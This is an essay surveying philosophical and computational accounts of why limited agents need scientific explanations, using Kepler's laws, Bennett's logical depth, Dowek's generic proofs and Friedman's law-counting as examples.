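# When and why scientific explanation is needed: accounts based on saved computation, brevity and limited agents

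## What a scientific explanation is, and three limits on those who use one

A scientific explanation is an answer to why something happens, rather than a record that it does. Present-day philosophical discussion of explanation more or less begins with a 1948 paper by Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, and most of it concerns what makes an answer explanatory. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists also ask why anyone needs explanations at all. One reply is that people and machines need them because they have limited time, memory and means of communicating, and that a being without those limits might not need them.

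### Tycho's observations and Kepler's laws

Tycho Brahe (1546–1601), a Danish nobleman, thought poorly of the tables of planetary motion in use in his day and set out to record the planets' positions ten times more accurately (Fowler, *Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler*). He observed without a telescope for some thirty years and produced a very long list of dates and angles. His best measurements were accurate to within 2 arcminutes, or a thirtieth of a degree. *Kepler's Planetary Laws*, in the online MacTutor history of mathematics archive, compares this to the breadth of a hair at arm's length.

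Johannes Kepler joined him in Prague in 1600, began working on the orbit of Mars, and over the next two decades derived three generalisations from the list. Each planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. The line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so the planet speeds up as it nears the Sun. The square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its mean distance from the Sun. For instance, Mars's mean distance from the Sun is 1.524 times the Earth's. The cube of 1.524 is 3.54, and the square root of that, 1.88, is the length of the Martian year in Earth years.

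Kepler's laws add little to Tycho's list for a night on which Tycho measured Mars, since the position is already on the page and calculating it from the laws takes a good deal of arithmetic. But the laws also give a position for every night missing from the list. Kepler's *Rudolphine Tables* of 1627 were accurate enough to predict that Mercury would cross the face of the Sun in 1631. Pierre Gassendi observed the crossing that year, thirty years after Tycho's death and one year after Kepler's.

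The laws also take up far less room. Seven numbers fix a planet's orbit and its place on it: the size, elongation and tilt of the ellipse, two angles for how it lies in space, the period, and the planet's position at some starting date. The third law reduces these to six, because the period follows from the size. The orbits drift slowly, so this description becomes a little less accurate over the centuries. The laws were impressive because they were accurate as well as short. Earlier astronomers had compact models too, but those typically erred by several degrees. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Johannes Kepler* (2008), the system Kepler left was nearly 100 times more accurate. *Kepler's Planetary System and the Rudolphine Tables* (2014), a set of university course notes, puts the gain more cautiously at between ten and a hundred times.

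The laws can also be used to work out what would happen in cases that never occur, such as how Jupiter would appear to move if its orbit were as elongated as that of Mars. No list of observed positions, however long, could provide this. How far the laws can be extended to such cases depends on the evidence. In 1630 astronomers had decent grounds for applying them to hypothetical orbits of the planets they knew, but weaker grounds for applying them to a planet nobody had seen.

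Kepler did not think his work was finished, because he still wanted to know what moved the planets. He supposed that rays from a rotating Sun pushed them round while a kind of magnetism drew them in and out. That physics was wrong, and Newton's replaced it. Kepler's laws account for the positions in Tycho's list, but the laws themselves also need to be accounted for. Theories of explanation differ on whether the laws explain the positions or only restate them well.

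### Three questions about explanation

Philosophers call the fact or regularity to be explained the *explanandum*, and whatever explains it the *explanans*. A why-question has the form "why is it that P?", where P states the explanandum. P can describe a single event, such as the position of Mars last night, or a regularity, such as Mars moving faster when it is nearer the Sun. Not every accurate statement about P answers the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a field guide to birds, which may describe a species' appearance perfectly without explaining anything a biologist wants to know about it.

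People often confuse three questions about explanation. The first is what counts as an explanation, that is, what an explanans must be like and how it must relate to the explanandum. The second is which facts need explaining and which can simply be accepted. The third is when a given agent, whether a person, a community or a machine, needs an explanation.

Kepler's early career shows how the first two can differ. In 1595, as a young teacher in Graz, he asked why the planets had the number, sizes and motions that they had and no others. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography, the question itself broke with medieval tradition, which took the naturalness of the universe as reason enough. After most of a summer of false starts, he found an answer. There are exactly five regular solids, and nesting them between the spheres of the planets leaves room for exactly six planets.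 With one adjustment for Mercury, the distances came out within 5 percent for every planet except Jupiter. This had the form of a good answer, since it derived the number of planets from something more basic. But there are more than six planets, so what Kepler was trying to explain was false. His other question, why the outer planets take longer to go round, did have an answer, and pursuing it led him to his third law.

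One person may need an explanation of a fact when another does not. From the 1610s Kepler published ephemerides, booklets that list the planets' positions for each day of the coming year. An astrologer who owned the current year's booklet could cast horoscopes until December without knowing that planets move in ellipses, but whoever had to compute the next year's booklet needed Kepler's laws or another way to calculate the positions.

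The third question is the subject here, but answering it requires attention to the first two. If an explanation is by definition whatever meets some person's need to understand, then nothing is an explanation until someone needs it, but if an explanation is a fact about causes, then explanations exist whether or not anyone needs them. The second question matters because searching for an explanation takes time and effort, as Kepler's lost summer shows, and an agent wastes both on a fact that has no explanation of the kind sought. Lombrozo, in *The Instrumental Value of Explanations*, observes that the practical value of explanation is harder to see than that of prediction and control, which is plain. The research she reviews suggests that looking for explanations improves people's later prediction and control indirectly, by helping them find and confirm useful theories.

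### The standard accounts of what counts

Hempel and Oppenheim's *deductive-nomological* account ("nomological" means roughly "lawful") treats an explanation as an argument. The premises must be true, the explanandum (what is to be explained) must follow from them deductively, and at least one premise must be a law of nature that the deduction needs. For example, we can derive where Mars will be next month from Newton's laws of motion and gravitation and the masses, present positions and velocities of the Sun and Mars. On this account, the derivation explains why Mars is there when the time comes, because it shows that the event was to be expected. A generalisation that is true only by accident cannot replace the law. The law that gases expand when heated at constant pressure can explain why a particular gas expanded, but the fact that every member of the 1964 Greensbury school board was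 bald cannot explain why one of them was. Where the laws are statistical, Hempel required only that the premises make the event highly probable. Much of the later work began as a reply to this account and its counterexamples.

Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher developed unificationist accounts, in which explanation depends on everything a science accepts rather than on a single argument. In these accounts, a theory explains by letting scientists derive many different phenomena from few premises, or with the same few patterns of argument. Newton's theory explains planets, moons, tides and falling stones in this way, whereas earlier science had treated them separately.

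On causal accounts, to explain an event is to say what caused it. In 1962, Michael Scriven gave the example of a knee that strikes a desk and tips over an inkwell. He held that "The impact of my knee caused the inkwell to tip" explains the spill, even though the sentence contains no law and is not an argument. Wesley Salmon developed a fuller version in which an explanation traces the physical processes and interactions that lead up to the event.

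In pragmatic accounts, an explanation is an answer that one person gives to another's question in a particular setting, and the setting helps determine what the question is. For example, "Why was Mars there last night?" may mean "Why was Mars there rather than where the old tables put it?" or "Why was Mars there rather than Jupiter?" An answer that satisfies someone asking one of these questions can fail to answer the other.

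### Memory, time and communication

What an agent needs depends on its limits. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that much of what people regard as intelligence comes from three limits. A human life allows less than a million hours of experience, one brain has a fixed capacity to compute, and nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another. These limits differ between agents. Engineers can give a machine many lifetimes' worth of data, add processors, and copy what one system has learned straight into the next. Griffiths does not list memory separately, but an account of explanation should, because an agent can often save computation by storing more, or save storage by computing more. A *limited agent* is a person, community or machine with finite memory, time and means of communication. Each of these three limits has its own measure.

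*Description length* is the number of symbols or bits needed to state something in a fixed language. If the language weren't fixed, anyone could make any description short by inventing a symbol for the thing described. *Running time* is the number of computing steps needed to get an answer from a description. *Communication cost* is the effort it takes a speaker to produce a message and a listener to process it.

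The digits of pi show that these differ. In 1706 John Machin found that

$$\pi = 16 \arctan\tfrac{1}{5} - 4 \arctan\tfrac{1}{239}, \qquad \arctan x = x - \tfrac{x^3}{3} + \tfrac{x^5}{5} - \dots$$

That single line determines every digit of pi, but calculating the millionth digit from it takes a lot of work. Each further term of the series for 1/5 pins down about 1.4 more digits, so the calculation needs about 700,000 terms, each a number up to a million digits long. By ordinary long division, that takes on the order of a trillion small steps. Mathematicians have much faster methods, but those take work too. Someone with a printed table of the first million digits can look up the answer at once. The table takes up about 3.3 million bits, though, while the formula takes up a line, and it doesn't give any digits after the millionth.

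Communication follows neither of the other two measures. Reading the table aloud at two digits a second would take nearly six days. Reading Machin's line takes a few seconds if the listener knows what an arctangent is. A listener who doesn't must first learn some trigonometry, and the teaching then counts as part of the communication. If the listener cares only about the millionth digit, the shortest message is that one digit, which is useless for anything else.

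Griffiths gives a similar example, the Rubik's cube. Researchers have shown that any scrambled cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but the shortest solutions have little structure and are stored in a huge lookup table. The fastest human solvers use around 50 moves, but their methods fit in a short booklet.

Kepler's readers met the same trade. To find Mars on a given date from his laws, one starts with the angle M that the planet would have covered since its closest approach to the Sun had it moved at a constant rate, and looks for another angle, E, such that

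$$M = E - e \sin E,$$

where e, about 0.093 for Mars, measures the elongation of the orbit. No formula in elementary functions gives E from M, so the astronomer has to guess and correct. With M at 90 degrees and a first guess of 90 for E, the first correction gives 95.33 degrees and the second 95.31, after which the answer hardly moves. Then comes the trigonometry for the planet's direction from the Sun, a similar calculation for the Earth, and the conversion to a direction in the sky. According to *Kepler's Planetary System and the Rudolphine Tables*, the need to solve this equation did more than anything else to impede the use of Kepler's tables. He had included ready-made approximate solutions, spending pages to save his readers steps, and some astronomers still preferred to replace the area law with an easier rule. In 1650 the Silesian astronomer Maria Cunitz published a book of tables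 meant to simplify his.

Communication also took a lot of effort. The *Rudolphine Tables* devoted 275 pages to background and instructions for use and 104 to the planetary tables themselves. Kepler had set out his evidence for the first two laws in *Astronomia Nova* (1609), but so few people could follow the book that, by the course notes' estimate, its argument quite possibly influenced no one but Kepler himself. Most astronomers took the results from his later textbook and from the tables.

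All of this was slow, but it was *tractable*. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. With Machin's formula and long division, computing twice as many digits takes about four times the work. Opening a lock with 100 on-off switches and one correct setting is intractable if the only method is to try the settings one by one. Each extra switch doubles the work, and at a billion tries a second the full search would take about 40 trillion years. "The setting that opens the lock" is a short and accurate description of the answer, but nobody could use it to open the lock because finding the setting would take too long.

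A tractable problem can still take too long to solve in practice, even though its running time is polynomial. The distinction between tractable and intractable problems still matters for theories of thinking because, as Lieder and Griffiths (2020) point out in *Resource-rational analysis*, the problems people seem to solve are often intractable to solve exactly. They therefore adopt a standard from artificial intelligence called *bounded optimality*, which compares the program an agent runs with other programs the same hardware could run, rather than with an ideal reasoner that has unlimited computing power.

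There are four main positions in the dispute over whether explanations should be treated the same way. On the saved-work view, agents need explanations because their time, memory and means of communication are limited, and an explanation is worth having because it makes later questions less work to answer. On the compression view, to explain data is to restate them in a shorter form from which one can recover them, exactly or approximately. On the message view, an explanation is a short message that a speaker fits to what a particular listener knows and wants to find out. On the worldly view, an explanation is a relation between things in the world, such as cause and effect, and it holds regardless of anyone's limits.

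## Explanation as work saved later

On the saved-work view, an explanation takes time to find or learn, but it then lets an agent answer many related questions faster. Agents therefore need explanations most when they will face many such questions and computing is scarce. In Kepler's day, for example, anyone compiling the next year's ephemeris had to work out 1,825 daily positions by hand for the five planets visible to the naked eye.

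### Mach's economy of thought

Ernst Mach (1838–1916), an Austrian physicist and philosopher, argued for an early version of this view in an 1882 lecture in Vienna and again in *The Science of Mechanics* (1883). He thought the purpose of science was to spare people experience, since someone who can reconstruct a fact in thought doesn't need to observe it. One of his examples was the bending of light. A ray changes direction when it enters water at an angle. Instead of listing the change for every angle, physicists remember that the sine of the incoming angle divided by the sine of the outgoing angle is always the same number, about 1.33 for water. From this they can work out that a ray arriving at 30 degrees to the perpendicular travels through the water at about 22 degrees. Mach believed that nature contains only the individual cases of bending, and that people made the law to reconstruct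 them.

Mach did not separate saving memory from saving work. Remembering one number instead of a list saves memory but adds work, as does using Machin's formula instead of a table of the digits of pi. Mach's remarks on algebra are closer to the idea of saving work. He held that algebra lets people do the operations shared by many numerical problems once, leaving only a little work for each case. For example, someone who has worked out that $(a+b)^2 = a^2 + 2ab + b^2$ can square 103 by adding 10,000, 600 and 9. But Mach had no way to measure how much work a piece of knowledge saves.

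### Logical depth

In a 1988 paper, Charles Bennett, a physicist and computer scientist at IBM, proposed measuring the value of a message by the work that its sender has plausibly done and its receiver need not repeat. Vereshchagin and Shen quote the passage and his examples in *Algorithmic statistics* (2016). A record of coin tosses contains a lot of information but has little value. An ephemeris, a table of the positions of planets and other bodies in the sky, contains no more information than the equations of motion and starting positions used to calculate it, but it saves its owner the calculation. In *Computation and Civilization* (2013), a talk to users of high-performance computers, Bennett called the opposite problem, in which people have the information but cannot compute enough to use it, the "irony of inscrutability".

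*Logical depth* is Bennett's measure of that work. According to *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023), a history of this branch of mathematics, Bennett's first and simplest definition made the depth of a string of symbols the running time of the shortest program that makes a fixed general-purpose computer print the string and stop. Under this definition, tiny differences in program length can matter too much. Suppose the shortest program for a string has 1,000 bits and runs for a century, while another program for the same string has 1,003 bits and runs for a second. The string would count as a century deep, although three extra bits are little reason to dismiss the quick program.

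Bennett's *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) therefore uses two numbers. It defines a string as *d-deep with s bits of significance* if every program that produces the string in fewer than *d* steps can itself be generated by a program at least *s* bits shorter. Bennett treats each of those surplus bits as an ad hoc assumption, so a claim that the string arose in fewer than *d* steps needs at least *s* bits of ad hoc assumptions. With *s* at 20, the claim is about as believable as a fair coin landing tails 20 times in a row, which happens roughly once in a million tries.

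Bennett illustrates this in *Complexity in the Universe*. A string of coin tosses is shallow because the shortest program that produces it writes it out in full, which is fast. A string of a million zeros is also shallow, because a very short program can print it quickly with a simple loop. The second million digits of pi may be deep. A program that contains them is fast but far longer than necessary, while the known short programs have to calculate pi and discard the first million digits. Nobody has proved that these digits are deep, because nobody has ruled out a program that is both short and fast.

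Bennett also showed that a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one. A deep string is therefore the result of a long calculation, and its receiver could not have produced it quickly from a short description. How much work it saves depends on what the receiver already has. A second copy of an ephemeris is as deep as the first, but it saves no work for someone who has the first. Depth is also a poor guide to whether a message is worth getting, because proving that a particular string is deep takes exponential effort.

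Bennett took the shortest program that outputs a string to be the string's most plausible explanation, so here the equations of motion would be the explanation and the ephemeris would be what they explain. The saved-work view borrows his measure of value and applies it to explanations themselves. Bennett's closest term for such an explanation is a *wise* object, a deep object from which one can quickly compute a large and interesting family of other deep objects. It takes a lot of computation to obtain, but it makes many hard questions quick to answer. One of his examples is a complete record of the right answers to a class of hard puzzles. Few people would say that this lookup table explains why the answers are right.

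### Dowek's account

In *Explanation*, the logician Dowek (2023) began with a practical problem. A clerk who refuses a customer a loan owes them an explanation, and if the bank hands the decision to a computer, the computer has to supply one too. Programmers then need a formal definition of an explanation. Dowek first tried the simplest candidate, that an explanation of a statement is a proof of it.

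Some proofs do seem to show why a result is true as well as that it is true. One example is the proof that the three lines cutting the sides of a triangle ABC in half at right angles meet at one point. Every point on one of these lines is equally far from the two ends of its side. So the point where the lines for AB and BC cross is as far from A as from B, and as far from B as from C. It is therefore as far from A as from C, which means it is also on the third line.

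Other proofs don't explain why their results are true. One example is multiplying 7678 by 3706 by hand, which gives partial products of 46,068, 5,374,600 and 23,034,000 that add up to 28,454,668. Dowek doubts that there is anything to explain about the product of two arbitrary numbers. Multiplying 12345679 (there is no 8) by 36 gives partial products of 74,074,074 and 370,370,370, which add up to 444,444,444. The calculation is of the same kind, but most people would want to know why every digit of the answer is a 4.

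Dowek finds the reason by looking for a general statement of which this one is a case. Both 36 and 444444444 are multiples of 4, so one can rewrite the multiplication as

$$12345679 \times 9 \times 4 = 111111111 \times 4.$$

Nothing here depends on the 4. Once someone has checked the lemma $12345679 \times 9 = 111111111$, they can multiply both sides by any digit *n* and get

$$12345679 \times 9 \times n = 111111111 \times n.$$

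Setting *n* to 4 gives the row of fours, and setting it to 7 shows that $12345679 \times 63 = 777777777$. Lewis Carroll used this as a trick at children's parties. He would ask a child for a favourite digit, multiply it by 9 in his head, and have the child multiply 12345679 by the result.

The lemma still needs explaining, and Dowek explains it by turning it into a long division of 111111111 by 9. The first 1 gives 0 and leaves 1. Bringing down the next 1 makes 11, which gives 1 and leaves 2. Then 21 gives 2 and leaves 3. In general, if *n* is left over, the next number to divide is $10n + 1 = 9n + (n+1)$, which gives the digit *n* and leaves $n + 1$. The pattern breaks when 8 is left over, because 9 goes into the next number, 81, exactly 9 times, so the answer ends in 79 and has no 8.

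The same argument applies beyond the original sum. Dividing the 81 by 9 leaves no remainder, so the division can start again, and 18 ones divided by 9 give 12345679012345679. The argument also works in other bases. In base 5, for example, 124 × 4 = 1111, and 124 skips the 3 just as 12345679 skips the 8. Dowek holds that the more general the intermediate statement, the more explanatory the proof.

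He therefore defines an explanation of a statement as a proof that first establishes a general statement in a *generic* way and then specialises it to the case in question. A generic proof reasons about an unspecified *n* instead of going through the values one by one. Logicians call the step from "this holds for an arbitrary *n*" to "this holds for every *n*" the introduction of a universal quantifier, and the step from there to "this holds for 4" its elimination. A proof that makes both steps in succession contains a *cut*. Putting 4 in place of *n* from the start always removes the cut, but the proof then works only for 4.

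Proof theory gives the saved-work view some support, which Dowek does not mention. In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently showed that removing the cuts from a proof can lengthen it by more than any fixed stack of exponentials, partly because a proof without cuts has to prove a lemma again each time the lemma is used.

The equation $x^2 = 1800$ illustrates the difference between a generic proof and a list of cases. One can prove that no whole number solves it by squaring all 43 numbers from 0 to 42, finding that none gives 1800, and then arguing that the squares of larger numbers are too big. A shorter proof uses only the facts that $42^2 = 1764$, that $43^2 = 1849$, and that larger numbers have larger squares. Dowek counts only the shorter proof as explanatory. It also saves work later, because the same two squares show that none of the 84 whole numbers from 1765 to 1848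 is a perfect square.

The four colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries always differ. The statement is general, but it has no generic proof. The proof that Appel, Haken and Koch completed in 1976 reduces all possible maps to 1,482 cases, and a computer then checks that each has the property the proof requires. To Dowek, it looks like a coincidence that all 1,482 pass, and one that needs explaining. He accepts that the boundary between proofs that explain and proofs that don't is vague, since a proof with 2 cases can still explain and one with 12 explains less well. However, counting cases gives odd results. It suggests that a proof published in 1997, which needs only 633 configurations, explains the theorem more than twice as well, which is hard to believe.

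With a weather forecast, there isn't even a general statement to explain the result. If a numerical model predicts that tomorrow's temperature in Tokyo will be 19°C, the calculation proves that figure for the model's simplified world, but nobody can say why it is 19 and not 18. Dowek puts a simple picture classifier in the same group. It labels a new photograph a dog because the photograph is closer on average to the stored dog pictures than to the cat pictures, without considering ears or muzzles. In such cases people sometimes look for a general statement that would provide an explanation. If rain in Paris really were usually followed by rain in Strasbourg the next day, this would explain rain in Strasbourg, but numerical forecasts are more accurate.

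A general rule can also explain the refusal in the loan case. If the bank refuses every applicant without a guarantor, applying that rule to this applicant explains the refusal. A rule against applicants with brown eyes would explain a refusal equally well. Dowek accepts this because he regards explanation as something people need before they can argue about fairness, not as a justification.

Dowek then extends the definition from proofs to algorithms. In modern logic, a generic proof is a procedure that turns any value of *n* into a proof for that value, so he redefines an explanation as an algorithm paired with an input. For example, a book arrives in the post because someone ordered it from a bookshop. The order is the input and the shop is the algorithm. But this definition also counts the weather forecast as an explanation, with the numerical model as the algorithm and the sensor readings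 as the input. To exclude it, Dowek adds that the program must be small and run fast. The weather model fails because it is large and runs for so long that nobody can follow it step by step. He concludes that explanations come in degrees, and that shorter and faster programs give deeper explanations.

Dowek's use of "deep" is nearly the opposite of Bennett's. For Bennett, a string is deep when all of its shortest and near-shortest programs run slowly. Such a string has no deep explanation by Dowek's standard. It is also the kind of string people would most like to receive ready-made, because computing it would take so long.

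### When an explanation pays for itself

A simple inequality shows how the parts of the saved-work view fit together. It is an illustration and not a result from the literature. Let $c_0$ be the cost of answering a question without the explanation, $c_1$ the cost of answering it with the explanation, *F* the cost of finding and learning the explanation, and *n* the number of later questions to which it applies. The explanation pays when

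$$n\,(c_0 - c_1) > F.$$

The break-even number is the smallest *n* for which this holds.

In Dowek's example, we can count one operation for multiplying or dividing a pair of numbers from the times table, and one for adding up each column, ignoring carries. Multiplying 12345679 by 36 in the ordinary way takes 16 digit multiplications and 9 column additions, so $c_0$ is 25. With the lemma, we divide 36 by 9 to get 4 and then multiply each of the nine ones by 4, so $c_1$ is 10. The lemma therefore saves 15 operations per question. Checking it takes 8 multiplications, so someone who only has to check it needs 18 operations for the first question, which is already fewer than 25.

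But somebody had to find the lemma. It applies to only eight two-digit multipliers (18, 27 and so on up to 81), so using it once for each saves 120 operations. Checking it takes 8, so one person who uses it this way saves work overall only if the search takes less effort than 112 operations. Sharing the lemma can make a longer search worthwhile. Suppose the search took as much effort as 1,000 operations, and everyone who hears of the lemma checks it and uses it once. Each person then saves 15 − 8 = 7 operations, so the total saving exceeds the effort of the search once 143 people have used it. A community can therefore save work through explanations that would take any member alone more effort to find than they save, provided that passing them on takes little effort.

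Dowek's more general result saves more work per question and applies to more questions. The table shows how much work it takes to multiply by 36 in the nine-digit, 18-digit and 27-digit versions of the trick.

| Digits in the answer | Operations by ordinary multiplication | Operations with the general result | Operations saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| 18 | 52 | 19 | 33 |
| 27 | 79 | 28 | 51 |

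Someone who knew only the original lemma would have to check the 18-digit version separately, with another 17 multiplications, while someone who understands how the remainders rise to 8 and return to zero already knows that it works. Working out the argument about remainders also takes effort, which digit operations measure poorly.

Nobody has a shortcut for 7678 × 3706, so $c_1$ equals $c_0$, the left side of the inequality is zero, and no number of questions would justify a search. This fits Dowek's sense that there is nothing to explain. The forecast for Tokyo is similar, because tomorrow's forecast takes as long to compute as today's did.

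The inequality applies only to answers of equal quality, so it doesn't settle whether to prefer a quick rule about rain in Strasbourg to a slower, more accurate forecast. It also leaves out the time spent checking whether a rule applies, which can grow until an agent with many learned rules is slower than one with none. To use the inequality, the agent must also be able to estimate *n* in advance, which is particularly doubtful in science because nobody has yet thought of many of the later questions.

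### Explanations as a source of new predictions

Douglas (2009), in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, focuses on those unforeseen questions. She argues that finite minds need explanations to make a complicated world manageable, and that in science the main use of an explanation is to help people think of new predictions to test. If a prediction fails, they revise the explanation. For example, when Uranus strayed from the path astronomers had derived from Newton's laws, they used the laws to work out that another planet, Neptune, was pulling on it. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, but in that case it was because the laws themselves were wrong.

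Hempel and Oppenheim had made a similar point in 1948, when they wrote that scientific explanation is important because of its potential predictive force. Douglas found that Hempel cut that passage when he reprinted the paper in 1965. By then, critics had rejected the stricter claim that explanation and prediction have the same logical form, so that any adequate explanation of an event could have been used to predict it. Douglas rejects that claim too. On her account, an explanation must help people predict other things, even if they could not have used it to predict the event it explains.

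Each of the standard accounts of explanation describes one way of reaching new predictions. A scientist who knows a law can deduce what will happen under new conditions, and one who knows a cause can follow the process forward. For example, someone who learns that low pressure brings rain will start predicting rain from it, be wrong on some days, and find that temperature and moisture also matter. Knowing a mechanism helps people locate the part that failed when a prediction goes wrong. Unification lets them apply one theory to cases where the domains of earlier theories met. Newton's theory did this for meteorites, which seemed to belong partly with the planets and partly with falling stones. Douglas concludes that philosophers need not choose one of these accounts as correct.

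Douglas uses the same test to exclude explanations that aren't scientific. Kipling's story of how the leopard got its spots gives a cause, but it doesn't help a reader predict whether any other animal will have spots. In terms of saved work, it makes no later question easier to answer. Readers may still feel that they understand. Drawing on work by the philosopher J. D. Trout, she argues that this feeling is weak evidence, because overconfidence and hindsight can produce it just as well as a good explanation can.

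The break-even inequality takes *n*, the number of questions, as given, but Douglas argues that having an explanation leads people to ask questions they would not otherwise have asked. Dowek's result is a small example, since few people would think to try the trick in base 20 without it. The extra questions make an explanation more valuable, but they also make its value hard to estimate beforehand. They also make it less clear whether the explanation saves work. Nobody was going to search for Neptune by brute calculation, so the explanation mostly gave astronomers a reason to do more work rather than sparing them any.

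### Experiments on explaining and later prediction

Douglas argues from examples and does not measure whether explanations help. Psychologists have tested something close to this by asking people to explain what they are studying and then seeing how well they do. Lombrozo describes experiments she and Joseph Jay Williams published in 2010. Participants studied eight robots from an alien planet, four from each of two categories. A fairly obvious feature sorted six of the eight correctly, and a subtler one sorted all of them. The researchers asked some participants to explain why each robot belonged to its category. Others described the robots, thought aloud, or studied them however they liked. The researchers then took the robots away and tested which rules people had found.

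Most participants found the 75 percent rule. Those who had explained were significantly more likely than any of the other groups to find the rule that always worked, although everyone had seen the same robots. Lombrozo interprets this to mean that people who try to explain look for a pattern that covers every case, and so are less willing to settle for one with exceptions. The rule that always worked is also better for later prediction, because if new robots follow the same pattern, someone using the 75 percent rule will misclassify about one in four.

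The robots were designed to have a perfect rule, but real categories often have none. Williams, Lombrozo and a colleague also tested categories in which no pattern fitted every case, and there, asking people to explain slowed their learning. One would expect this if explaining is work done now to save work later, because searching for a general rule takes effort even when none exists.

Explaining also changes what people remember. Legare and Lombrozo gave preschool children a toy in which a crank turned a fan through a set of coloured gears. Some children explained the toy and others observed it, for equal lengths of time. The explainers knew more about what made it work, such as the importance of a gear's size and shape, while the observers were better at remembering irrelevant details, such as a gear's colour. The explainers had learned more of what would help them predict how the toy behaves,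 without spending extra time studying it.

Similar effects appear with ordinary school material. In a 1994 study, Chi and colleagues compared students who explained passages about the circulatory system with students who read the text twice. The explainers did better both on questions that the text answered directly and on questions that required inference. Their better results on the inference questions are stronger evidence for the saved-work view, because remembering the text was not enough to answer them.

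Legare and colleagues told preschool children about a character choosing between two foods, such as milkshakes, one of which had something like a leaf in it. They asked the children to predict some choices and to explain others that had already been made. The children took account of the contamination more often when explaining, and often mentioned germs or "yucky stuff" that they had failed to consider when predicting. Lombrozo cites this as evidence that explaining brings out causal reasoning that would not otherwise occur. But it also shows that children can know enough to explain a choice and still not use that knowledge to predict one.

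Together, the experiments suggest that asking people to explain tends to lead them to more general rules and to causes. Where such rules and causes exist, finding them helps people with new cases. The experiments mostly measure what people learned rather than how long they later took to answer questions, so they don't show that explaining saves more work than it takes. People also seem to be poor judges of the benefit of explaining. In research by Rozenblit and Keil that Lombrozo also reviews, people greatly overestimated how well they could explain things like zippers and helicopters, though they overestimated less after trying to explain them.

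### Lookup tables and faster computers

An obvious objection to the saved-work view is that many things save work without explaining anything. A printed table of the eight products in Carroll's trick would answer each question in one step, while someone using the lemma needs ten. If saved work were all that mattered, the table would be the better explanation. Similarly, a faster computer saves work on every question, but people don't consider buying one an explanation.

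Dowek's demand for generality rules out the table. Compiling it by ordinary multiplication proves eight separate statements, and Dowek's definition is meant to exclude proofs by cases. The table also doesn't help with the 18-digit version or with another base. An ephemeris is limited in the same way, since it covers only a fixed range of dates. The computer reduces both $c_0$ and $c_1$ in the inequality, but it isn't a proof of any statement. If calculation becomes a thousand times faster, avoiding the 15 operations saves a thousandth as much time, while finding the lemma takes as much human effort as before. A faster computer therefore reduces the need for explanations.

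Long multiplication is harder to exclude than the weather model, which failed for being large and slow. It is a short, fast procedure, and a generic proof shows that it gives the right product for any two numbers. Applying it to 7678 and 3706 proves that their product is 28,454,668. This proof is an explanation by Dowek's final definition, yet he gives the same calculation as a clear example of a proof that explains nothing.

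Dowek suggests a possible cut-off, requiring that the program and its input together be smaller than the statement they explain. But this would exclude his own best example. In ordinary notation, $12345679 \times 36 = 444444444$ takes 21 symbols, while the general statement $12345679 \times 9 \times n = 111111111 \times n$ takes 24, even without a proof.

Generality is also easy to manufacture. Having multiplied 7678 by 3706 the long way, one can multiply both sides by *n* to get $7678 \times 3706 \times n = 28454668 \times n$ for every *n*, and then set *n* to 1. This proves a general statement generically and specialises it, just as the proof about the row of fours does, but all of the work is still in the original multiplication. The two cases differ because people have a use for the other instances of Carroll's lemma and none for the multiples of 28,454,668. The demand for generality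 must therefore be combined with the break-even inequality, which counts only questions that someone will actually ask. Whether a general proof explains anything then depends partly on what people want to know, which is a difficulty for a purely logical definition of explanation.

A defender could say that long multiplication doesn't explain a product to people who can already multiply, because it saves them no work. For someone who could only count, it would replace some 28 million steps with a few dozen. That person would gain an excellent method and perhaps a little explanation, since they could see that the product ends in 8 because 8 × 6 is 48. But they would hardly know why the product was 28,454,668.

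Douglas's barometer example is a bigger problem for the saved-work view. The rule "When the barometer falls, expect rain" is general, short, quick to apply and useful on many days, but a falling barometer does not explain the rain. Requiring explanations to save work and be general does not exclude this rule. Supporters of the saved-work view can add a requirement about causes, or they can offer the view only as an account of when explanations are worth having and leave open what counts as one.

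## Explanation as compression

On the compression view, an explanation captures many facts in a short description. Kepler's three laws and a few numbers for each planet, for example, replace a long list of positions. Supporters of this view disagree about what to minimize. Michael Friedman counted laws, Philip Kitcher counted patterns of argument, and later writers influenced by computer science count bits.

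### Counting laws

Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, asked what scientists gain when they derive one law from another. One of his examples is the kinetic theory, which treats a gas as a crowd of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. Physicists can use it to derive the Boyle–Charles law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. If the theory did nothing else, Friedman thought, it would only replace one unexplained fact with another. But physicists can derive other facts from the same laws of mechanics, including how fast gases diffuse, how much heat it takes to warm them, Kepler's laws and Galileo's law of falling bodies. Friedman concluded that the essence of scientific explanation is to reduce the number of independent facts that people have to accept without a reason.

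This let him answer an old complaint that science explains nothing because its most basic laws are themselves unexplained. He argued that the basic laws can be as strange as those of quantum mechanics, so long as there are fewer mysteries than before.

Laws are hard to count. Someone could join Kepler's laws to Galileo's law with "and" and call the result one law. That looks like cheating, but a real law can also be split in two. Newton's mechanics, for example, is logically equivalent to the pair of statements "Kepler's laws hold" and "If Kepler's laws hold, so does Newton's mechanics". Friedman replied that people's only reason for accepting the second statement may be that they already accept Newton's mechanics. He therefore counted only parts that are *independently acceptable*, meaning roughly that someone could have enough evidence for the part without having enough for the whole. On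 his account, a statement is a single law if it can't be split into such parts.

Let con(*S*) be the set of consequences of a law *S* that are acceptable independently of *S*, and let #(*A*) be the smallest number of single laws that are together equivalent to a set *A*. In its simplest form, Friedman's definition is that *S* explains a law in con(*S*) when

$$\#(\text{con}(S) \cup \{S\}) < \#(\text{con}(S)).$$

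Suppose Kepler's laws count as one law, Galileo's law as another, and Newton's mechanics as a third from which both follow. Newton's mechanics explains the other two because it reduces the number of laws we have to state from two to one. The conjunction "Kepler's laws and Galileo's law" still counts as two laws, so it explains neither of its parts.

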